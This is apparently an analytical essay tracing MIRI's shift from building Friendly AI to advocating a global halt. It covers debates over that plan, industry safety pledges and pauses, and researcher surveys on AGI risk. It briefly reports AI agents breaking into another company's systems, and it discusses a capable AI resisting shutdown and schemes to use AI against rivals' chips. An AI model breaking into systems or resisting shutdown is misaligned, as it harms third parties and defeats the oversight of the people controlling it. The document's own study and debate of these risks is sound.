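MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) explains that Muehlhauser, then the director, was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build Friendly AI. When they revised the bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on a mission to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". That wording allowed MIRI to build the AI, advise the people who build it or try to persuade everyone to stop, and MIRI eventually tried the last two.

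Yudkowsky still thought in terms of building friendly AI. At the October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, he said that civilisation wasn't handling friendliness on its own, so the mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of finding an AGI project thirty years later, just as it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He said the successful project didn't have to be in MIRI's basement, but from the start its members would need to be far more concerned about safety than any existing project had been.

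MIRI had been doing research, training people in rational thinking and running an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, but MIRI (2013) announced that it would do only research. A separate organisation took over the training, and Singularity University acquired the Summit. MIRI also cut back on public outreach, which it thought institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do better because of their universities' prestige.

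MIRI planned for most of its research to be mathematical. It divided the open problems of Friendly AI into philosophical ones, such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody could yet state clearly, and mathematical ones, which could be stated precisely. It hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones over time. Few people could do useful philosophical work on the subject, whereas a mathematician could work on a well-stated problem without caring whether it mattered for AI. When MIRI posted a draft result, the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours. These are good reasons to think that mathematics was easier to organise, but they don't show that the mathematical problems were the ones most likely to decide whether an AI would be safe.

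One of these problems was central to the institute's plan. Suppose an AI rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version is safe, and the new version will also take an action only when it can prove that the action is safe. The old version can't foresee everything the new one will do, so it reasons in general terms. It knows that the new version will prove each action safe before taking it. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it has to believe that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, the AI has to believe this about its own system.

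The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this fails. If a system of this kind can prove the sentence "if I can prove *P*, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. A system that could prove the sentence for every *P* could therefore prove anything, including that 2 + 2 = 5. The AI could choose a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor. If the proof system could be weakened only a hundred times, the AI and its successors could approve only a hundred rewrites, and the institute had imagined a million. MIRI called this problem the "Löbian obstacle".

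The institute made some progress on problems like this. In November 2012, a four-person workshop found a way around a related limit, Alfred Tarski's 1936 result that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The workshop's system assigned probabilities to sentences instead of marking them true or false, so it could describe its own probabilities almost exactly. MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimated that the institute made public about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined. The estimate reflects a productive year, but also how little technical work the institute had published on its main problem in its first dozen years. Encouraged by the results, MIRI planned in 2014 to cut outreach further and put more into the mathematics.

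### A plan that needed somebody else's project

By 2017 the institute had moved from extrapolating humanity's wishes to the more limited goal of an AI that carries out particular tasks. MIRI (2017) planned backwards from a good future, asking at each stage what would most likely have come before it. It concluded that people would need a long, stable period in which to decide what future they wanted. To get one, they would first have to end the period in which a careless group could destroy the world with AGI. The most likely way to do that was with an AGI that could safely do a small set of science and engineering tasks and had no more ability than those tasks required.

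MIRI thought that a project that built such a system would need good security, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good and enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. It did not believe that any project met all its conditions. It also expected that most kinds of AGI could not be made safe afterwards without delays of several years, so developers had to choose a suitable kind in advance. MIRI's own role was to learn which kinds were suitable and tell leading developers. It had originally planned to solve the problem and then build the AI itself, but now, at least in public, it planned to help somebody else do both.

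The institute spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and hoped to hire around ten researchers and engineers over the next two years. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), which several staff members wrote and the executive director, Nate Soares, endorsed, describes the work the new hires would do. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program measures how wrong the system's answers are, makes tiny changes to the system's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The result is usually a neural network, the opaque kind of program that Yudkowsky had worried about in 2006. MIRI wanted to find a different, equally general basis for AI that people could understand from the beginning. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, mostly in the programming language Haskell.

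Soares called the aim of this work "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. When he was ten, he couldn't understand how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. By twenty he could, because he had learned the better concepts mathematicians had worked out. He thought everybody was still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

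Soares's best example of success was "logical induction", a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It had no practical use for people building AI, and he said it wasn't meant to have any. He valued it because a few years earlier nobody had been able to write down any such method. He acknowledged that the evidence for this kind of progress came mostly from abstract argument and little from working demonstrations. Donors and other researchers therefore had to trust the institute's judgement about whether it was making progress.

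### Keeping the research private

The institute soon decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a particular reason to release them, which left outsiders with less evidence for judging its work. Soares thought that explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders would slow the work down. He also feared helping people build dangerous AI, and he compared two discoveries to show why that risk was hard to assess.

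Soares couldn't tell in advance whether his institute's discoveries would be safe to publish. A discovery might resemble interval arithmetic, which uses an upper and a lower limit instead of a single number so that the user knows how large any rounding error could be. It makes computers more reliable but no faster, and an insight like that would be safe to publish. But a discovery might also resemble probability theory, which can't identify a photograph of a cat by itself but which the people who developed machine learning relied on. Soares also reported that some researchers had been avoiding promising ideas for fear of where they might lead, and that they thought more freely in a room where everyone had agreed to share nothing.

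He expected the policy to hurt the institute by reducing outside criticism of its work, making it harder to attract staff and donors, and preventing other researchers from building on the work. In 2013 the institute had chosen mathematics partly because outsiders such as Gowers could easily engage with it, but five years later it gave up much of that advantage for its most important project.

### The 2020 admission

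MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. They had been moving too slowly to finish by the time they expected AGI to arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

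Two years earlier, Soares had written that none of those involved expected the research to end soon. A lack of money doesn't seem to explain what went wrong. MIRI's spending had risen to more than $7.4 million a year, although part of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic. Older lines of mathematical research continued, but they didn't provide a plan for building a safe AI in time. Meanwhile, other organisations were getting their best results from gradient descent, the method MIRI had hoped to replace.

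One small group's failure is weak evidence that friendliness is impossible, but better evidence against relying on a small group to achieve it first. The institute had thought about the problem for longer than almost anyone and cared about it intensely, yet in 2018 it could not tell how close it was to giving up.

The secrecy also makes the failure harder to learn from. Hardly anyone outside the institute can tell whether the theory was wrong or the work was merely badly organised. If the theory was wrong, an outside critic might have found the mistake early, and if the problem was only organisation, somebody else might want to try again. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee, speaking personally, described the research push of 2020 and 2021 as absolutely the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. An ambitious bet can be good and still fail, but donors would need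 to see the work to know whether this one was good.

### Asking governments to stop everyone

In 2023 MIRI made persuading governments and the public its main task. It explained in its January 2024 update that it had even less hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time, and that people outside the field had reacted to its warnings better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, the majority leader began by asking those present how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

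The institute also thought it had little time. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. At the end of the following year, MIRI (2024) stated that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. In a post on its communications strategy, MIRI wrote that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it thought nothing less would be enough. Where governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development quickly if they later decided to.

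Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in a note to the January 2024 update. She argued that MIRI was still best at technical research and should aim more of it at safety standards. She thought experimental evidence would do more than philosophical arguments to convince government scientists and the heads of AI laboratories, and she didn't expect much from regulation within three years.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November, members of MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of AI training runs and forbid research leading towards superintelligence. Because the countries wouldn't trust one another, inspectors would track the specialised chips that large training runs need. They acknowledged that governments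 did not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

This comes close to the relinquishment that Yudkowsky had rejected in 2001, when he asked to see a test case such as the abolition of nuclear weapons. No such case had appeared, but he had become much more pessimistic about the alternative. In its 2024 update, the institute admitted that its policy work was also "very unlikely to save us". The treaty answers only part of his old objection. A data centre full of chips is easier to find than a hacker in a basement, but better chips and algorithms would make dangerous training runs smaller every year.

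The institute did not want the halt to be permanent, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. It still believed that people should solve friendliness before anyone built advanced AI. In 2001 it had hoped to ensure this by being faster than everyone else, but after 2023 it tried to get everyone to wait.

### Whether the plan was bad from the start

Dai, who had argued against the old plan since 2004, rejects the possible defence that the institute was right to try because nobody in 2013 knew how hard friendliness would be. In his 2025 post, he gives five reasons why it would have been a bad plan even if the technical problem had turned out to be easy.

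Dai begins with ethics. An AI that shapes the whole future has to embody some view of what makes a moral claim true, a subject philosophers call metaethics. Yudkowsky was prepared to rely on a view he had developed himself. Dai considers it reckless to build any controversial philosophy into such a machine, especially against a deadline. One commenter asked whether a person who thinks academic philosophy is in a bad state should have to wait for philosophers to agree. But Dai's objection doesn't depend on philosophers being right. If most people who study a question reject someone's answer, he has less reason to be sure enough of it to impose it on everybody.

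Dai also doubts that a small team could have found every hidden danger. Suppose a design has 20 fatal flaws and the team has a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 20 is only 36%. Dai concludes that a sensible team would never have become confident enough to switch on its AI, making the plan pointless, and that a team willing to switch it on anyway would have been reckless.

Another commenter thought that a team might be right to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked everything several times and had found a fair way to decide how to use it. Dai answered with an example from cryptography. Some codes with published mathematical proofs of security have later turned out to be breakable because a proof assumed something false about what an attacker could do. Anyone in the field could check those proofs, and many had good reason to look for mistakes. A team working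 quickly and in secret would have had much less help finding mistakes.

Success would have been a problem too, because it would have given a few people temporary power to change or destroy the world. Dai adds that most of the world, if asked, would have refused to let them try. Finally, he argues that the plan predictably encouraged other groups to join the race.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment he called three-quarters his honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He agreed that most of these problems are very bad but thought that nobody can avoid them. He expected that an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would follow better procedures but still use untested ethics, overlook hidden dangers, put a few people in a position to seize power and subject everyone to a risk that most of them didn't want. If it waited for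 the world's consent, somebody else would build the AI first. A list of faults therefore can't show that the plan was wrong unless Dai also has a better one.

Byrnes is right that the comparison matters. A team that is 60% sure of its AI should not switch it on if nobody else would build one, but it might reasonably do so if a rival is about to switch on an AI that is 90% likely to kill everyone. Dai, however, has an alternative, which is to delay AI and use the time to make people more intelligent, so the two men disagree mostly about whether a long delay is possible. By 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to prefer making people more intelligent first, too. Byrnes also treats differences of degree as unimportant. A public project could let thousands of outsiders look for flaws and could ask voters what they wanted, and even if it did both badly, it would do them better than a small private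 team.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether this had been the institute's plan. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade. He remembered them trying to make technical progress, create a wider field that could help, and improve the judgement of people who would make important decisions about AGI. He objected to Dai's original description of the plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", and Dai changed it to "world-altering".

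The documents suggest each man is right about a different period. Yudkowsky's 2011 talk and the bylaws compromise support Dai's account of the years up to 2013, and the 2017 strategy fits Habryka's memory better. The years of private research are harder to judge. A former MIRI researcher recalled discussions there about using an AI to destroy the world's advanced computer chips, but couldn't tell how large a part MIRI expected to play in any such scheme. Dai thought destroying the chips would achieve little, because everyone would start building new ones the next day.

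Habryka also gave the institute credit for stopping. Around 2011, Carl Shulman had predicted that a small team could be set up to abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe, and Habryka thought events had proved him right. The institute did drop its main project when it lost hope in it, but what it gave up was a theory that wasn't working. A team would find it much harder to stop if it had a working AGI that it couldn't prove safe and a rival a few months behind.

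### Whether the institute helped to start its rivals

According to an article that Dai cites, Shane Legg first learned about AGI from a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky later made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel, and Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the subject seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was answering Yudkowsky, a critic, and may have enjoyed crediting him with what he most opposed.

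Byrnes points out that these events have little to do with the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky could have given talks and introduced people or worked on an AI, either one without the other. Byrnes doubts that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, was trying to beat MIRI to AGI, since DeepMind followed a very different line of research and Hassabis probably expected MIRI to fail. The talk in 2000 came before Yudkowsky turned to safety, so it is evidence of the institute's early wish to move fast. Byrnes thinks that drawing attention to powerful AI probably brought it closer, but that the attention also helped create the field of alignment.

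Yudkowsky probably helped DeepMind at an important moment, but the evidence doesn't show how much later DeepMind would have started without him, or whether another company would have taken its place. For OpenAI, the evidence is mainly Altman's word.

The institute may have had more influence through its reasoning than through its introductions. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that somebody would build AGI, so a careful group should build it first. Any group that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument. OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 about how much of the field Google controlled after buying DeepMind. People who left OpenAI because they wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders may all have been sincere, but each new organisation added another team to the race, which in the model by Armstrong and colleagues usually raises the risk for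 everyone.

### Later promises about order

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human and give most of the work to that AI. This was a version of the idea that people should build limited AI first and use it to make stronger AI safe.

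Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. The promise covered only an amount of effort, and OpenAI had not said that it would hold back superintelligence if four years turned out to be too short.

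Anthropic went further, promising in its 2023 policy to pause the development of more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race model predicts this kind of behaviour. But a promise to pause is most valuable in a close race, since a company with a long lead can take its time without having promised to.

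Other people have asked for a rule that would bind every developer. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. The commenter who had defended a careful team's right to go ahead signed the statement, and Dai asked how the two views were compatible. The commenter replied that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to do so anyway, it might be right for a group with a real solution to build it first. Dai answered that people are too ready to see themselves as careful and others as reckless.

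In August 2026, six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both it and OpenAI paused some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped part of the training that prepared its newest models for release, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In a post at the end of that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Evidently a company can pause without a formal promise, and a promise doesn't guarantee that it will. The pauses also show that competition doesn't always prevent developers from stopping for a few weeks. But these developers stopped after something had gone wrong, when they still had the chance to correct it. Yudkowsky thought nobody would have that chance with a superintelligence.

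On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who had questioned Yudkowsky at the 2013 meeting and now led Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The proposal for coordination met more resistance. Within days, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and later that month President Trump said the United States would not slow down.

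Amodei asked developers to slow down and let outsiders watch, which is much less than the Statement on Superintelligence or MIRI's treaty would require. Evaluators can tell a company that its safety work has fallen behind, but the company still decides whether to wait. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI made such a decision again in late September, when it paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

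## Interviews and surveys: what AI researchers said when asked

Most AI researchers never wrote anything about Friendly AI, although they are the people who would have to do safety research or wait for it. Evidence of their views comes mainly from a few interviews and surveys.

One of the earliest efforts to gather AI researchers' views was a panel set up in 2008 by Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He invited well-known researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. According to the panel's interim report, its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. They still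 saw value in more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. The panel therefore supported a kind of safety research without accepting the Singularity Institute's main reason for it. The report records what this group of leading researchers could agree on. Because Horvitz chose the members and they published no vote, it doesn't show how many of their colleagues shared those views.

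### Kruel's questions

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers individually. He asked them when machines would match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, how fast such machines might improve themselves, how likely they were to cause human extinction, and whether safety research should come first. *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a tabulation by the research group AI Impacts, covers 37 experts and gives 2012 as the probable end of the series. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series from 2011 to 2013 and lists several interviews that Kruel published elsewhere.

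Kruel had no fixed method for choosing people. He wrote to researchers who were famous or often cited, people he found by searching, and anyone his readers suggested, and he published every answer he had permission to publish. Kruel's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011) reports that most of the experts he had written to had not replied, and that a few who had replied asked him not to publish their answers. Nobody can calculate a response rate because there is no total for the emails he sent.

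Kruel twice changed his question about whether friendliness research should come before advanced AI. He first asked whether it was "important to figure out how to make AI provably friendly to us", and to human values, "before attempting to solve artificial general intelligence". But a note underneath was about how much more money people should spend on reducing the risks. Someone could want more money for safety without wanting AGI to wait, so a plain yes or no to this version is hard to interpret. He next asked how important it was to make AI provably friendly before anyone built a system that could radically rewrite itself.

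Some readers disliked the phrase "provably friendly", and one admitted not knowing what it meant despite having read several posts on the subject. Kruel dropped it and asked in the final version how important it was to "research risks" from such a system "before attempting to build one". This is much easier to agree with, because even a researcher who has to reject the first version, believing that nobody can prove anything about an AGI's behaviour, can accept it.

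Kruel also wanted to influence the people he was questioning. He introduced the interviews as an attempt to "raise and estimate" academics' awareness of the risks, and told one critic that the important thing was to introduce them to the idea. Readers helped him word the questions, and one suggested asking whether respondents knew certain formal theories of ideal AI, such as Gödel machines, partly to make them less dismissive. The same reader conceded, in the comments on Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #2*, that a scientific survey would have had to test the effect of such a leading question. The interviews are therefore much more useful for learning the reasons people gave than for estimating how many researchers held each view.

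### Whether friendliness should come first

Most researchers on narrow systems who saw no need to solve friendliness first thought that AGI was too far away to worry about, or that the idea made no sense. Pat Hayes, known for his work on representing everyday knowledge in logic, said there was no reason to expect a manufactured system to have any emotional attitude towards people, friendly or unfriendly. He took "friendly" in its ordinary sense. Proponents of Friendly AI agreed that a machine might feel nothing for people, and this worried them.

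Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona had a more practical reason. He said people could already build highly specialised assistants and keep the ethical decisions for themselves, and couldn't go further until they had solved general problems such as vision, reading and reasoning. William Uther, who was familiar with some of the formal theories of general AI, thought friendliness was a worthwhile goal for a small number of researchers. He didn't consider it urgent, because he thought AI was hard and expected machines smarter than humans to speed up progress only moderately at first.

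Several people who were building general-purpose AI objected to the demand for a proof that an AI would be friendly. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3*, Pei Wang asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had had to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. He argued that an AI's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so people have to educate it to be friendly, and no proof can guarantee the result. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book about giving machines a conscience, compared the demand to forbidding births until a baby's DNA could prove that it would never sin.

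Both comparisons assume that people can survive the failures. An early aeroplane could kill its pilot and perhaps a few people on the ground, and engineers learned from each crash. Wang's point about education is stronger because it applies even to a very careful builder. But Yudkowsky's 2001 design also relied on teaching, and the difficulty was giving the AI a reason to accept what it learned as a correction to its goals. Wang accepted that AI could lead to human extinction, but he thought the same was true of physics, chemistry and biology, and that this was no reason to stop.

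Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who invented the Gödel machine, raised another objection by quoting one of his papers, which says that attempts to ensure "there will be only provably friendly AIs seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving AI, many users will give it many different goals, and competition will decide which goals survive. Schmidhuber doubted that one group's success would bind everyone else, much as Yudkowsky had doubted that a ban would, but he didn't argue that friendliness is impossible. A reader of the interview was surprised that he hadn't concluded that nobody should publish the recipe.

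Others wanted safety research to proceed alongside work on AGI. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, said that spending on it should start slightly above the existing amount and grow to vastly more "as we get closer to AGI". Shane Legg, by then at DeepMind, described a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers could usefully address some theoretical questions in advance, but he expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of how an AGI would work. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student helping to design a self-improving AGI, didn't think anyone could solve safety before intelligence, because designing a safe intelligent system includes designing the intelligent system itself.

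Only a few came close to saying that safety had to come first. Richard Loosemore, who wanted to build AGI on the model of the human mind, said that making it provably friendly was "absolutely essential" but "not a difficult task at all". He thought the Singularity Institute had made the problem impossible by insisting on the wrong kind of AI. Kevin Korb, who worked on statistical reasoning and the discovery of causes, answered the milder final version of the question. He called such research "the key issue in the ethics of AI" and said that work on AGI might have to stop without a good case for going ahead. He wasn't asking anybody to stop yet, because he believed no project was anywhere near success.

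People might expect researchers who thought AGI was close to be the most anxious to solve friendliness first. The answers don't follow that pattern:

| Researcher | Kind of system | Even chance of human-level AI by | Whether safety should come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | General | 2020 | Essential, but not difficult |
| Legg | General | 2028 | Some theory first, but most of it needs a clearer idea of AGI |
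| Wang | General | 2030 | No, because nobody can prove it |
| Nilsson | Narrow | 2050 | Alongside AGI, growing over time |
| Korb | Narrow | 2200 | Yes, and work on AGI may have to stop |

The two researchers who put the most weight on safety gave the earliest and the latest dates. Five people are too few to establish a trend, and they answered different versions of the question. But the interviews show that thinking the problem was too far off doesn't fully explain why so few AI researchers accepted the institute's view that Friendly AI research should come first. Wang and Schmidhuber expected powerful general AI within their own careers and still rejected the demand for proof in advance.

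AI Impacts found that 20 respondents gave complete answers about dates. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. Of 27 respondents whose predictions were detailed enough for a separate MIRI dataset, AI Impacts classed 10 as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. AGI researchers gave earlier dates but were a tiny part of the field, so the medians probably give their estimates too much weight.

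### What they thought about extinction

AI Impacts judged that most of Kruel's respondents found human extinction from AI implausible. Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Brandon Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, put the probability below 1%, and Peter Gacs, who studied the theory of computation, put it near 1%. Legg, the clearest exception, put the probability of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

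Kruel asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, and defined the term as a self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved harmless. Nobody knew how to prove any AGI harmless, so the definition covered every AGI that anyone expected to see. Demski noted that it also covered some existing programs, which had done little damage. Respondents who took "badly done" to mean carelessly built were answering a different question from those who used Kruel's definition.

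Some of the low estimates depended on other people doing safety work, so they are a poor reason to skip that work. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, thought people would be so worried about misuse that they would take precautions. Korb saw every prospect of building an AI that behaved reasonably, but said people should make sure they did a good job.

Nilsson's numbers puzzled several readers. He gave human-level AI an even chance by 2050, and a 90% chance of improving itself to a superhuman level within five years. Yet he put the chance of extinction this century at only 0.01%. One reader thought this figure was so low because Nilsson measured intelligence by how many human jobs a machine could do. A machine that orders office supplies very well needs no goal beyond completing its orders. This explanation makes the estimate consistent with the others,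 but it assumes that builders will automate jobs without creating a system that plans more broadly, which was one of the main points in dispute.

Uther considered a deliberate attack on humanity by machines very unlikely. He expected AI problems to resemble the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. Uther found such accidents less worrying because the machine isn't trying to hurt anybody, and he thought an off switch would be a simple solution in most cases. Yudkowsky's worries included machines that do harm without hating anyone, and he expected a capable AI to have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

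Several respondents named climate change, nuclear weapons or biological research as greater dangers than AI. Readers complained that these respondents were confusing terrible disasters with extinction, since some people would probably survive a nuclear war. The complaint is fair if the question is only about extinction. But a researcher may reasonably care almost as much about half of humanity dying as about everyone dying, and may prefer to work on the danger that seems more likely.

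### AGI projects and their attention to safety

A few years later the subject was more respectable. In December 2015 NIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, held a symposium in Montreal on the effects of machine learning on society, with Bostrom and Legg among the speakers. The event is evidence that researchers were willing to discuss long-term safety in public, but not that they had accepted the case for it, because organisers choose the speakers and people may attend out of curiosity. Researchers were still far from agreement. Earlier that year Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had compared worrying about evil superintelligent machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

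Saying that safety matters also takes much less effort than working on it. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched for every group that was trying to build AGI and found 45, spread over 30 countries. He read what each had published and sorted the projects into four categories by their attention to safety. A project was active if it had people working on AGI safety, moderate if it acknowledged the problem without a dedicated effort, and dismissive if it argued that the concern was mistaken. He classed the rest as unspecified.

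Most projects in Baum's earlier inventory were not active on safety. In 2020 McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the search and found 72 projects in 37 countries, including some that the earlier search had missed. Most of these were not active on safety either. Goertzel, Wang and others had argued that builders would learn how to make AGI safe while building it. The two inventories suggest that most builders weren't visibly trying to learn this yet.

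Counting projects can be misleading, however. A programmer working alone and a laboratory with hundreds of staff each count as one project. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the three largest projects in 2017, were both active on safety. A small group that published nothing on safety may still have thought about it carefully. A company may also employ a safety team without letting it delay a release, so a project that is active on safety might not put it first.

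### The large surveys

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, objected that Bostrom's book relied on surveys that included too many people already interested in AGI. He asked the AAAI's elected fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, about two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away, and a quarter said it would never come. Etzioni concluded that experts didn't regard it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that he had not addressed Bostrom's explanation of why such a machine could be dangerous. Etzioni had asked only about dates, and someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years may still want safety research to start now, particularly if the research will take 30.

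AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the fourth, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

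In each survey AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The date hardly moved in the first six years and then came 17 years closer in two. If safety research takes a fixed number of years, researchers had lost a large part of the time they thought they had. But the dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people could do every occupation too, and the second date should be no later than the first. Respondents had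 evidently not worked out a consistent view of the future, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the gap.

Support for safety research also grew. In 2016, 48% of respondents thought society should give it a higher priority than it had at the time, compared with 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. These answers support the mildest demand for putting safety first, that money and talent should shift towards it, but they are not evidence either way on whether AGI should wait. Respondents could also agree without knowing how little safety research there was.

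In 2016, AI Impacts came closer to asking whether safety work should come first. It gave researchers a summary of Russell's argument that a highly capable AI might pursue a badly chosen objective in ways people don't want. About 70% thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but nearly two-thirds considered it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. Many apparently agreed with Yudkowsky that the problem was real, but not that work on it had to begin early. They may have expected, as Legg did, that it would become easier once they knew what advanced AI looked like.

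Portfolio reports that the median estimate of extinction risk was 10% in 2024, up from 5% in 2023. The average was much higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. AI Impacts counted permanent and similarly severe loss of human power as well as extinction, so these aren't estimates of extinction alone.

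AI Impacts' respondents gave much higher estimates of the risk of disaster than the people Kruel interviewed. Kruel told people to assume that somebody had built a self-modifying AGI without proving it harmless. AI Impacts' respondents had to allow for the possibility that nobody ever would, which should have made their estimates lower. AI Impacts' broader definition of disaster probably explains part of the difference, and twelve years of progress in AI probably explains another part. The two groups also contain different people, and it isn't possible to tell how much each of these factors matters.

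The percentages also do not describe the whole field. If 51% of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10%, that is about 760 people, fewer than 4% of those AI Impacts invited. Those who did not answer may hold similar views, but people who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in a survey about its future. In 2023 AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by offering payment and revealing little about the subject beforehand. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in its latest survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. The survey may therefore have missed many of the people who know the most advanced systems best.

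Few surveyors have asked researchers directly whether AI development should slow down, but Cybernews, a technology publication, did so in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly four in ten of the 103 researchers polled thought that development of the most advanced systems should slow. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term. The poll is too small to settle much, but it suggests that a researcher can take the danger seriously, expect a good outcome and still oppose a slowdown.

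### Interest and expertise

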